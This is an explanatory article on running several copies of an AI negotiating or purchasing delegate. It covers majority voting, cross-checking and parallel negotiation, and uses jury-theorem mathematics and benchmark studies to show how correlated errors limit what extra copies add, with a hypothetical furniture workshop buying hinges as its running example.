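# Running parallel copies of an AI delegate: voting, cross-checking and simultaneous negotiation

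## What it means to run several copies of one AI delegate

An AI delegate is an AI agent that negotiates or makes purchases for a person or firm, called the principal. The other side of the deal, which may be a person, a firm or another AI agent, is the counterparty. Because a delegate is software, its principal can run many copies of it at once, each with the same underlying language model and instructions. Copies can work together on one decision or separately on several deals. How much reliability they add depends largely on how often they make the same mistakes.

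AI delegates have already traded with one another on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a 2026 experiment, Claude models bought, sold and haggled for employees of the company's San Francisco office for one week. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*, 69 employees took part with a budget of $100 each. Claude interviewed them beforehand about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy, their target prices and their preferred negotiating style. Every copy of a delegate would share instructions like those a principal gives in such an interview.

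In a hypothetical business example, a furniture workshop with nine employees and no purchasing department needs 4,000 steel hinges. The owner gives a buying agent a specification, a delivery date and a price cap of €1.80 per hinge, the highest price at which any copy of the agent may close a deal. The agent must find a supplier, read its contract and decide whether to sign. One supplier quotes €1.65, but clause 9 of its twelve pages of terms lets it pass on increases in the cost of steel. The agent has to work out whether that clause could take the price above €1.80. A single copy might misread it, and the owner may never notice.

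### Voting, cross-checking and parallel negotiation

In voting, every copy receives the same offer, contract and owner's instructions. Each works alone and returns one answer from a short list, such as sign, refuse or ask the owner. A simple program counts the answers and passes on the most common one, along with the tally.

Cross-checking also starts from a single document, but here each copy reports how it reads the terms, such as the price, the delivery date, the notice period and what clause 9 permits. The program compares these readings point by point and lists the passages where they differ. The owner can look at these doubtful passages or send them to a lawyer, but still has to make the decision.

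In parallel negotiation, each copy negotiates with a different counterparty, and each of these negotiations is called a thread. For example, five copies with the same price cap write to five hinge makers, and the owner picks from up to five offers. The copies can't outvote one another because each is dealing with a different supplier. If all five misunderstand the workshop's specification in the same way, any offers they get will be for the wrong hinge.

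A firm with a human buyer has no real equivalent to running several copies. A buyer who reads a contract three times starts the second reading with the first one in mind. Three different buyers would cost three salaries, and each would have their own idea of what the owner wants. One buyer can haggle with five suppliers in a week, but mostly one call at a time, and what the first supplier said affects the next conversation. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, remark that AI is unusual in letting users assemble a panel on demand. However, three buyers with different careers will probably notice different things in a contract, whereas three copies of one agent have learned from exactly the same training data.

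### Where differences between copies come from

If copies were perfectly deterministic, they would all write the same text when given the same input. Voting would be useless because every copy would cast the same vote, and cross-checking would turn up nothing.

Most of the variation that makes these methods possible comes from how language models generate text. A model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then draws the next token using a pseudo-random number generator. That token becomes part of the input for the next step, so early differences can grow. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) trace this process through an agent in *The Token Not Taken*. The agent's text becomes an action such as a search, and the resulting observation becomes part of the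 next input. Two copies whose search queries differ by one word may therefore read different web pages about the same hinge maker. The draws are only pseudo-random. Hydari and Iqbal point out that anyone who fixes the model, its input, the decoding settings, the numerical environment and the state of the random number generator will get the same output every time.

Operators can also turn off the random choice of tokens. A setting called temperature controls how freely the model departs from the most likely token, and at temperature 0 it always picks that token. Copies should then agree exactly, but on ordinary servers they often do not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, reports that the open-weight model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts when asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 for a 1,000-token answer about the physicist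 Richard Feynman. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

This happens because computers keep only a limited number of digits when they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting differences are usually too small to matter. But according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper on variability in language models, when two candidate tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

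*Stochastic CHAOS* also lists the scheduling of parallel computations among the causes, while Thinking Machines rejects that explanation for ordinary text generation and blames batch size. Its experiment is fairly strong evidence, because once the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 answers were identical. However, the fix slows the model. In a speed test on a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26. The fix also requires the model, the software and the type of chip to stay the same, and *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying the output of AI providers, cautions that real deployments often mix several. A workshop that rents its delegate from a cloud provider should expect some variation that it did not ask for.

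Even at temperature 0, a model can reach different conclusions on the same legal question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) prepared 500 questions from US federal appeals cases in which the judges had disagreed, and put each question 20 times to three models from 2024. Every answer had to name one of two parties as the rightful winner. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them; the models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. The models are proprietary, so the researchers could only guess at the cause, which might include rounding. The percentages are a poor guide to what the workshop would see, because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases, most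 questions about a hinge contract are less finely balanced, and current models may behave differently.

Finally, copies differ because they have seen different things. Hydari and Iqbal include memory, retrieved documents, web pages and live databases among the sources of variation, and fixing the random number generator doesn't remove any of these. In parallel negotiation such differences are unavoidable, and even desirable. After ten messages, the copy writing to a supplier in Porto and the copy writing to one in Brno have little in common beyond their instructions. In voting the differences are a problem, because a copy that has seen yesterday's price list is answering a slightly different question from a copy that has seen today's. If the owner wants several votes on one case, every copy has to work from the same fixed version of the file.

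### Self-consistency

The best-known method of voting with a single model is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) described in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They studied it on benchmark questions, mainly arithmetic and common-sense reasoning, rather than on negotiation. They showed the model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning before answering, then sampled many responses to the same question. They extracted the final answer from each response, ignoring the reasoning, and chose the most common one. If answers tied, they chose the one that had come up first.

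In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. When the model chose the most likely token at every step, it answered that she earns $14 a day. Five sampled responses gave $26, $18, $14, $18 and $18, so the vote returned $18, which is correct. The method is based on the idea that several lines of reasoning can lead to the right answer, while faulty ones tend to produce different wrong answers.

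PaLM-540B, then one of Google's largest models, solved 56.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K when it gave a single answer, choosing the likeliest token at each step. Taking a vote over 40 sampled answers raised this to 74.4%, averaged over ten runs. These results are now old, and researchers have since examined how far such gains extend to newer models. In most cases, 5 or 10 samples gave most of the improvement. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to answers to which the model assigned a higher probability, but plain counting worked better.

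The method needs answers that a program can match. This is easy on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers. Two draft emails to a supplier will hardly ever be identical, so there is no most common email to send. The workshop can have the copies vote on a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether clause 9 allows a price above €1.80. For anything more open-ended, it first has to draw up a short list of options.

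### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical argument for counting votes dates from 1785, when the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet considered a group that decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct. The modern version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), makes two assumptions. First, every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half. Second, the voters are independent, meaning that learning that one of them is right tells you nothing about whether another is. Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct majority rises as the (odd) number of voters grows, and it approaches 1.

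Let q be the per-case success probability, the chance that one copy gets a particular case right. For an odd number n of copies,

P(correct majority) = Σ C(n, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k copies out of n. Suppose each copy of the buying agent has a chance of q = 0.8 of reading clause 9 correctly. With three copies, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.896.

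Adding two copies can change the outcome only if the first three split two to one. Exactly one of the three is right with probability 0.096, and two more correct votes (probability 0.64) then make the majority correct, which raises the probability of a correct decision by about 0.061. Exactly two are right with probability 0.384, and two more wrong votes (probability 0.04) then make the majority wrong, which lowers it by about 0.015. Five copies therefore reach 0.942. If q is below one half, adding copies makes a correct decision less likely. At q = 0.4, the probability falls from 0.352 with three copies to 0.317 with five.

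A very reliable panel will often look divided. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that when 20 independent voters are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of votes, yet each side gets at least two votes in about 61% of them. An 18–2 tally therefore gives an owner no reason to conclude that the procedure has gone wrong.

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, breaks the theorem's premises down further: voters are equally competent, better than chance and independent, and each picks exactly one of two options. There must also be a correct option. Whether clause 9 permits a price above €1.80 has a correct answer, but the correct answer to whether the workshop should sign depends on what its owner wants and on facts such as next year's steel price.

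Copies of one delegate meet some of these conditions almost automatically. Sasahara and colleagues observe that repeated samples from one fixed model, on the same question and with unchanged settings, are independent and have the same probability q of being right, so the formula holds exactly for a two-way question. But the owner does not know q for that question. If the model tends to misread clauses like clause 9, extra copies make the wrong reading more likely to win. Across many contracts, q will be high for some and low for others, so when one copy makes a mistake, the next is more likely to make one too. Condorcet's independence assumption therefore fails across contracts, even though the copies never communicate.

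## How much accuracy extra copies add when their errors are correlated

Because q differs from contract to contract, the accuracy a vote can add depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. A fairly simple model of yes-or-no decisions gives the exact relationship.

### A separate chance of success for each case

As Yu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026), copies in this model are independent on each case but correlated across cases. A single copy's accuracy on a randomly picked case is μ, the average of q over all cases.

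The correlation between copies, ρ, puts a number on this. Score a copy 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. On a case with success probability q, two copies are both right with probability q². Across all cases, they are both right with a probability equal to the average of q². If the copies were independent across cases as well, that probability would be μ². The difference between the two is, by definition, the variance of q. Dividing it by the variance of one copy's score, μ(1 − μ), gives

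ρ = Var(q) / [μ(1 − μ)].

If q is the same for every case, ρ is 0. If q is always either 1 or 0, ρ is 1. The copies are then all right or all wrong together, so extra copies add no accuracy.

The effective number of votes follows from ρ. Take n copies on one randomly chosen case and average their scores. The variance of the sum of the scores contains n individual variances of μ(1 − μ) and n(n − 1) covariances of ρμ(1 − μ). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

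μ(1 − μ) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

For independent votes it would be μ(1 − μ)/n. The n correlated votes therefore give an average as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, for example, no number of copies is worth more than two independent votes. The formula comes from survey statistics, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, credit it to a 1965 textbook by Leslie Kish. People who live together tend to give similar answers, so four interviews in one household carry less information than four interviews with strangers.

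### Why three copies can beat five

Suppose q is 0.95 on 75% of the workshop's deals and 0.35 on the other 25%, perhaps because the hard deals contain clauses like clause 9. The owner can't tell which deals are hard. One copy is right 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 80% of the time. The average of q² is 0.7075, so the variance of q is 0.7075 − 0.64 = 0.0675, and ρ is 0.0675/0.16, or about 0.42.

| Copies | Right on easy deals (q = 0.95) | Right on hard deals (q = 0.35) | Right overall | Effective number of votes |
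|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 35.0% | 80.0% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 99.3% | 28.2% | 81.5% | 1.63 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 23.5% | 80.8% | 1.86 |
| 7 | 99.98% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 1.98 |
| Endless | 100% | 0% | 75.0% | 2.37 |

Three copies are 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one, but adding more lowers accuracy even though the effective number of votes keeps rising. Five copies are less accurate than three, seven are only as accurate as one, and an unlimited number would be right only on the easy deals.

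The curve turns because the gain on easy deals runs out sooner than the loss on hard ones. For an odd number n of copies, Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the change in accuracy on a case from adding two more as

C(n, (n + 1)/2) · [q(1 − q)]^((n + 1)/2) · (2q − 1).

The factor 2q − 1 is positive when q is above one half and negative when it is below, so adding copies always raises accuracy on the easy deals and lowers it on the hard ones. The size of the change also depends on q(1 − q), which is 0.0475 for the easy deals and 0.2275 for the hard ones. This factor appears once more with each further pair of copies, so the ratio of the gain on easy deals to the loss on hard deals falls to about a fifth of its previous value each time. Going from one copy to three adds 3.2 points to overall accuracy through the easy deals and subtracts 1.7 through the hard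 ones. Going from three to five adds only 0.5 and subtracts 1.2. With three copies, the vote is already correct on nearly all the easy deals, so more copies can add little there, but it is still correct on 28% of the hard deals, so accuracy on those can fall much further.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found a similar rise and fall when GPT-3.5 voted on multiple-choice physics questions, and explained it with the same division into easy and hard questions. They also derived a formula for the best number of votes for a population with two levels of q. With the workshop's figures, the formula gives 2.8, or three votes in practice.

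Other mixtures of cases produce other curves. Liu constructs five populations in which a single copy is right 75% of the time. As copies are added, accuracy stays flat in one, falls in another, dips and then recovers in a third, rises and then falls in a fourth, and slowly rises in the last. When cases with q equally far above and below one half are equally common, the gains from voting on the first group offset the losses on the second. For example, an equal mix of deals with q = 0.7 and q = 0.3 gives a combined accuracy of 50% for any number of copies.

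Adding a fourth copy to three also doesn't improve accuracy on a yes-or-no question if a coin toss settles ties. Any even number of votes is then exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it.

### Testing past deals with two runs each

The owner doesn't know how q, the chance that one copy is right, varies across the workshop's deals, and measuring it would take many runs on every contract. But *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that two runs per contract are enough to put bounds on the accuracy of a majority vote of three copies. The majority is right on a given contract with probability 3q² − 2q³. Scoring the two runs against known answers gives the averages of q and q² across contracts, leaving only the average of q³ unknown. Because q must lie between 0 and 1, the first two averages limit the third to a narrow range.

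Let c be the share of cases on which both runs are right, w the share on which both are wrong, and h half the share on which exactly one is right. A single copy's accuracy is then c + h. Rewritten in these terms, Liu's bounds on the gain from going to three votes are

smallest possible gain = h(h − w)/(h + w)

largest possible gain = h(c − h)/(h + c).

Three copies must beat one if h is greater than w, meaning that pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong. A vote can average away the randomness that causes pairs to split, but pairs that are both wrong may point to shared errors, which a vote would make more likely.

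In the example with 75% easy deals, exactly one run is right on 18.5% of deals and both are wrong on 10.75%. The example narrowly fails the test because 18.5% is less than twice 10.75%, or 21.5%. The bounds put the accuracy of a three-copy vote between 79.3% and 87.1%, and the true figure is 81.5%. Failing the test therefore means only that two runs per case can't rule out that voting hurts.

To try this on past deals, the owner needs old contracts and a yes-or-no question whose correct answer for each contract is now known, perhaps because a lawyer has since read them. The question might be whether the supplier's terms allowed a price above the cap. Two fresh copies, with the same model, settings, instructions and files as the copies that will later vote, each read every contract and answer the question. The owner then counts how often both, one or neither of them were right.

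Suppose both copies are right on 150 of 200 contracts, exactly one is right on 36, and neither is right on 14. Since 36 is more than twice 14, the test favours voting. A single copy is right 84% of the time, and the formulas give three copies an accuracy between 85.1% and 91.1%.

200 contracts are too few to rely on this result. The margin is 36 − 28 = 8 contracts, with a standard error of nearly 10, so it could easily be luck. With the same proportions, the owner would need about 1,100 contracts before the usual 95% confidence interval excluded zero. A large purchasing department may have that many, but a workshop with nine employees almost certainly doesn't.

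A weaker check doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Liu proves that going from one vote to three can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which two copies disagree. If two copies give different answers on 4% of contracts, three votes can add at most 2 percentage points. The owner can measure the disagreement rate on any set of contracts, including current ones, and may find that voting isn't worth setting up.

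Both checks require separate runs, because a provider that returns a stored answer to a repeated request would make the copies look far more consistent than they are. Liu imitated this on 128 mathematics problems by reusing each answer three times. The first two answers then always agreed, and the bounds shrank to a single predicted accuracy, which differed from the measured one by up to 0.78 points. The checks' results hold only for the delegate as tested, so a new model or changed instructions require a new test. They also provide little evidence about future deals that differ from the old ones.

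Liu tried the method on two yes-or-no benchmarks, which test whether two questions mean the same thing and whether a sentence answers a question. Three small models answered 8,192 items from each benchmark five times at each of three temperatures. Across the 18 combinations, ρ ranged from 0.23 to 0.98, and the effect of five votes ranged from a loss of 0.10 points to a gain of 2.57. Llama 3.1-8B had both the largest gain and the lowest ρ on the matching-questions task at temperature 2.0. At temperature 0.2, where its ρ was 0.87, it lost 0.06 points. But five votes at the high temperature were right only about 63% of the time, compared with about 65% for a single answer at the low one.

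The pairs also passed the test in two further experiments, each with 6,144 draws. In the first, which used longer pairs of questions, exactly one answer was right in 2,310 draws and both were wrong in 966. After allowing for sampling error, this guaranteed a gain of at least 0.70 points from three votes, and the observed gain was 3.22 points in a third run on part of the sample. The second experiment varied the prompt's wording at random. Its guaranteed gain was at least 0.72 points and its observed gain was 4.65. But its three votes were right only 81.15% of the time, while a single copy with a plain, fixed prompt was right 84.28% of the time on the same items. Even when the pairs pass the test, an owner may gain more from improving one copy's instructions than from adding votes.

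### How correlated repeated runs are

The available measurements of ρ come from benchmark questions and agent tasks, not deals. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) provides one large set, based on 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged whether a response to a reasoning question was correct, usually by comparing it with a reference answer, which is a little like checking a supplier's quote against a specification. Each model rated every item ten times under each of three prompts, at temperature 0.7.

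On the balanced part of the benchmark, where half the responses were correct, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Doubling the number of ratings would barely help. For Qwen3-1.7B, the least correlated model under the standard prompt, the formula gives 1.81 effective ratings from ten and 1.89 from twenty. Over all 42 combinations of model, prompt and data set, the upper limit on effective ratings, 1/ρ, ranged from 1.04 to 3.13. Larger models were not noticeably less correlated than smaller ones.

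These values of ρ are not quite the same as the ρ in the model above. Zhang and Martinez calculated them separately for correct and incorrect responses to leave out any difference in accuracy between the two groups. Including that difference would tend to raise ρ.

They also simulated how such correlations affect a vote. In the simulation, a single rating wrongly accepts 15% of bad items and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. The table also gives the effective number of votes for each value of ρ.

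| ρ | Effective votes from ten copies | One copy right | Majority of ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.90 | 1.1 | 86.5% | 86.5% |

At the correlations found on the balanced data, ten copies add about 2 points at best and often nothing. Even this may be optimistic, because the simulation draws q from beta distributions, a family of smooth curves, with averages well above one half. Under such a curve, cases with q above one half always outnumber cases equally far below it, and Liu shows that voting can't reduce accuracy when this holds. A workshop with a cluster of deals at q = 0.35 may not meet this condition, so voting could reduce its accuracy.

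Repeated runs on programming problems are similarly correlated. For *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), Zhou, Wen and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent problems, at a temperature of 0.3. Estimates of ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On about 80% of problems, a model's five runs either all passed or all failed. Different models can also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models used as judges were worth about two independent votes.

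A delegate that searches for suppliers, writes to them and reads their contracts can go wrong at many more points than a model answering one question. The closest evidence comes from *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026), which reports repeated runs of long professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of 87 tasks five times. Differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variance in its scores, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.78, and differences between runs of the same task accounted for the rest. At that ρ, five runs were worth about 1.2 independent ones.

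Sonnet failed 63 of the 87 tasks on every attempt and passed 12 on every attempt. A majority vote over pass/fail results could have differed from a single run only on the other 12. The reported pass rates imply that Sonnet passed those 12 on about 40% of attempts on average, so a majority vote would probably have turned more of them into failures than successes.

Other agents were also inconsistent. Sediqin and colleagues ran five agents on 50 of the tasks, and between 18% and 46% of tasks, depending on the agent, moved between pass, partial credit and fail over five runs. These percentages are uncertain. Sonnet's was the highest at 46%, but it was 25% in a separate set of runs on all 87 tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark graded only pass or fail, between 27% and 42% of tasks changed result. Claude Fable 5.1, a recent model, passed 43 of these tasks in its first run but failed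 21 of them at least once in the next four. High correlation and frequent inconsistency can occur together because a few tasks with middling pass rates cause most of the variation.

### What more copies reveal about a single deal

Voting sometimes raises accuracy considerably even when no number of copies is worth more than about two independent votes. Bay and Yearick analysed logs in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K up to 10,000 times each. They estimated ρ at 0.47, which limits the effective number of votes to 2.1, but voting still raised accuracy from 77% to 87%. Just two independent votes, with ties broken by a coin toss, would not have raised accuracy at all.

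The effective number of votes measures how precisely the average of repeated runs estimates μ, the delegate's overall accuracy. It isn't the number of independent voters whose majority would be equally accurate, so putting it into Condorcet's formula doesn't give the accuracy of the majority.

Two hypothetical delegates show how far apart these quantities can be. Each has an average accuracy of 80% and a ρ of 0.42, the same as in the workshop example. Delegate A is right 88.4% of the time on 90.5% of deals and always wrong on the rest. Delegate B is always right on 62.8% of deals and right 46.25% of the time on the rest. With endless copies, the vote would be right on 90.5% of deals for A but only 62.8% for B. Liu's general bounds are wider still, with the accuracy of endless copies at this μ and ρ falling anywhere between 61.5% and 98.5%. Two runs per contract can therefore help estimate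 the accuracy of a three-copy vote, but they are of very little use for estimating the accuracy of a hundred-copy vote.

Bay and Yearick argue that the modal answer, the one the model gives most often to a particular question, limits what voting can achieve. As the number of copies grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches the model's probability of giving it, so the vote settles on the modal answer, whether or not it is correct. Over many cases, accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the modal answer is right. For yes-or-no questions, that is the share of cases with q above one half, plus half of any with q exactly one half. In the workshop example, the limit is 75%.

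They also measured how correlated repeated runs on the same problem are once its difficulty is accounted for. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. Its success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions, and the estimated correlation was about 0.0007. Nearly all of the overall correlation between runs came from differences in difficulty between problems. This supports the assumption that copies are independent on any one case, at least for a fixed model with unchanged settings. It also reconciles the two limits, because ρ describes a whole collection of deals and the modal answer is specific to a single deal.

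The effective number of votes is still the right guide for an owner who wants to measure the delegate's accuracy. For this purpose, running more contracts is nearly always better than repeating runs on the same ones. With a ρ of 0.42, running 20 old contracts 20 times each gives as much information about μ as 44 independent observations. Running 200 contracts twice each uses the same number of runs but gives as much information as about 281. For the programming benchmark, Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval around the median model's score by only 14%.

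When a question has more than two possible answers, the most common answer can be correct even if q is below one half. In the experiment with 500 competition problems, a single answer was right about 27% of the time, and q exceeded one half on only 20% of problems. Voting still reached 45% accuracy by about 64 samples, and improved little afterwards, because the wrong answers were scattered over many values and the correct one often got the most votes. Yes-or-no questions lack this advantage because every mistake adds a vote to the same wrong answer. The workshop might therefore do better to ask its copies for the highest price per hinge that clause 9 permits, and compare that number with €1.80, than to ask whether the price could exceed the cap. No one appears to have tested this on contracts, and it won't help if most copies misread the clause in the same way.

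On any one deal, extra copies only raise the chance that the vote returns the answer a single copy is most likely to give. The closer q is to one half, the more copies it takes to make that result nearly certain. Three copies give the right answer 99.3% of the time if q is 0.95, but 101 copies do so only about 84% of the time if q is 0.55. If clause 9 is one of the hard cases, with a q of 0.35, a vote of 101 copies will return the wrong reading more than 99% of the time.

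## When agreement among copies is evidence that they are right

When five copies read clause 9 the same way, the owner still doesn't know q for that clause. Their agreement is reassuring only if they would probably have disagreed had they been wrong. How likely wrong copies are to disagree depends on the model, the question and the form of the answer. Researchers have studied this with benchmark questions and a puzzle, not with deals, and the part of their data most like a contract is a set of finance questions.

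### How wrong answers decide a plurality vote

Suppose the workshop asks eight copies for the highest price per hinge that clause 9 permits. The correct answer is €1.92, and three copies give it. If the other five answer €1.65, €1.65, €1.74, €1.80 and €2.10, the correct answer wins by three votes to two. But if four of them overlook the clause and answer €1.65, and the fifth answers €2.10, then €1.65 wins by four votes to three. The copies are equally accurate in both votes, but in the second more of them make the same mistake.

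The collision index measures this spread. It is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, are identical. If n copies are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, then

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)], summed over all the wrong answers.

In the first vote, only €1.65 appears more than once among the five wrong answers, so C = (2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.1. In the second, C = (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. For a yes-or-no question, C is always 1 because there is only one possible wrong answer. For a question with four options, C would be about 0.33 if the wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

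### How reasoning changes the mistakes

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how this affects voting. Althoubi used Qwen3, an open-weight model that can answer with reasoning on or off using the same weights, because two different models would also differ in training and perhaps size. The main comparison covers two sizes of Qwen3, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The study also included four other models, for a total of eight model settings. Each setting answered 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 answers, half of them from Qwen3.

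MATH-500, AIME and AMC are sets of mathematics problems with open-ended answers. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro has questions with ten. The last two columns of the table give the share of problems on which at most three of the eight answers were right.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 size | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | At most 3 of 8 right, off | At most 3 of 8 right, on |
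|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
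| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. On MATH-500, the smaller model gave 522 distinct answers without reasoning and 339 with it. On the multiple-choice questions the options stayed the same, so the rise there means wrong answers were concentrated on fewer options.

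The models also solve more problems with reasoning, and the problems they still get wrong may simply have more tempting wrong answers. To check this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. One benchmark had too few such problems for the larger model, but the index rose in the other nine comparisons, by a median of 0.124. Only three of those increases are statistically clear on their own, so the evidence is that all nine differences are in the same direction. Both models also come from one family.

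More concentrated mistakes should make voting less useful, but reasoning also leaves fewer problems on which the spread of mistakes matters. If most copies are right, the vote is right whatever mistakes the others make. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems with at most three right answers fell from 36.9% to 13.6% with reasoning, though this group includes problems that no copy solved, where voting could not help. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting among eight copies removed about a quarter of the errors left by a single answer, both in the four settings with reasoning and in the four without.

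An owner should turn reasoning on before adding votes. On MATH-500, a single answer from the smaller Qwen3 with reasoning was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a vote among eight answers without reasoning. The single answer also used fewer tokens, about 5,300 compared with 9,600 for the eight.

### How often agreement misleads

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement predicts correctness. The study used 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, asking each question 50 times. Ding measured agreement as the share of answers to a question that matched the most common one. Across twelve sets of runs on GPQA Diamond and AIME, the rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the most common answer was between 0.20 and 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect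 one.

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers but not the most accurate ones. On GPQA Diamond, its agreement was at least 80% in 77% of cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was prompted to reason step by step, its shared answer was wrong in 28% of the cases with that level of agreement.

These figures have several weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and no one recorded which model versions they used. Some of the benchmark's official answers may be wrong. The main data include no reasoning models, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025. When Ding reran 48 questions with recorded versions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the mini model but no more accurate. In a small check on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 48 questions ten times each, and 36% of its high-agreement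 answers were wrong.

Some of the agreement was also unrelated to the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that the model had partly been choosing answers by their position. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few questions.

On questions this hard, voting can raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on most of them. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small, older models on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, sampling 64 answers per question from each model. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered the chance of a correct result on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as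 66 or 70 percentage points while none lost more than 47.

When at least three quarters of the votes agreed, Qwen's answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. Llama did little better than guessing on this benchmark, so its result is a poor guide to how a competent delegate would perform. Qwen's result is more worrying, though Qwen also did poorly, getting about two thirds of its answers wrong overall.

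Some mistakes appear in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature 0 and 15 random samples all have the same wrong meaning. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, using trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

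They also tested a detector that flags questions on which a model's answers vary in meaning. Its score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. This partly follows from the definition, because there is no variation to detect when every answer is the same. The detector can score below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary.

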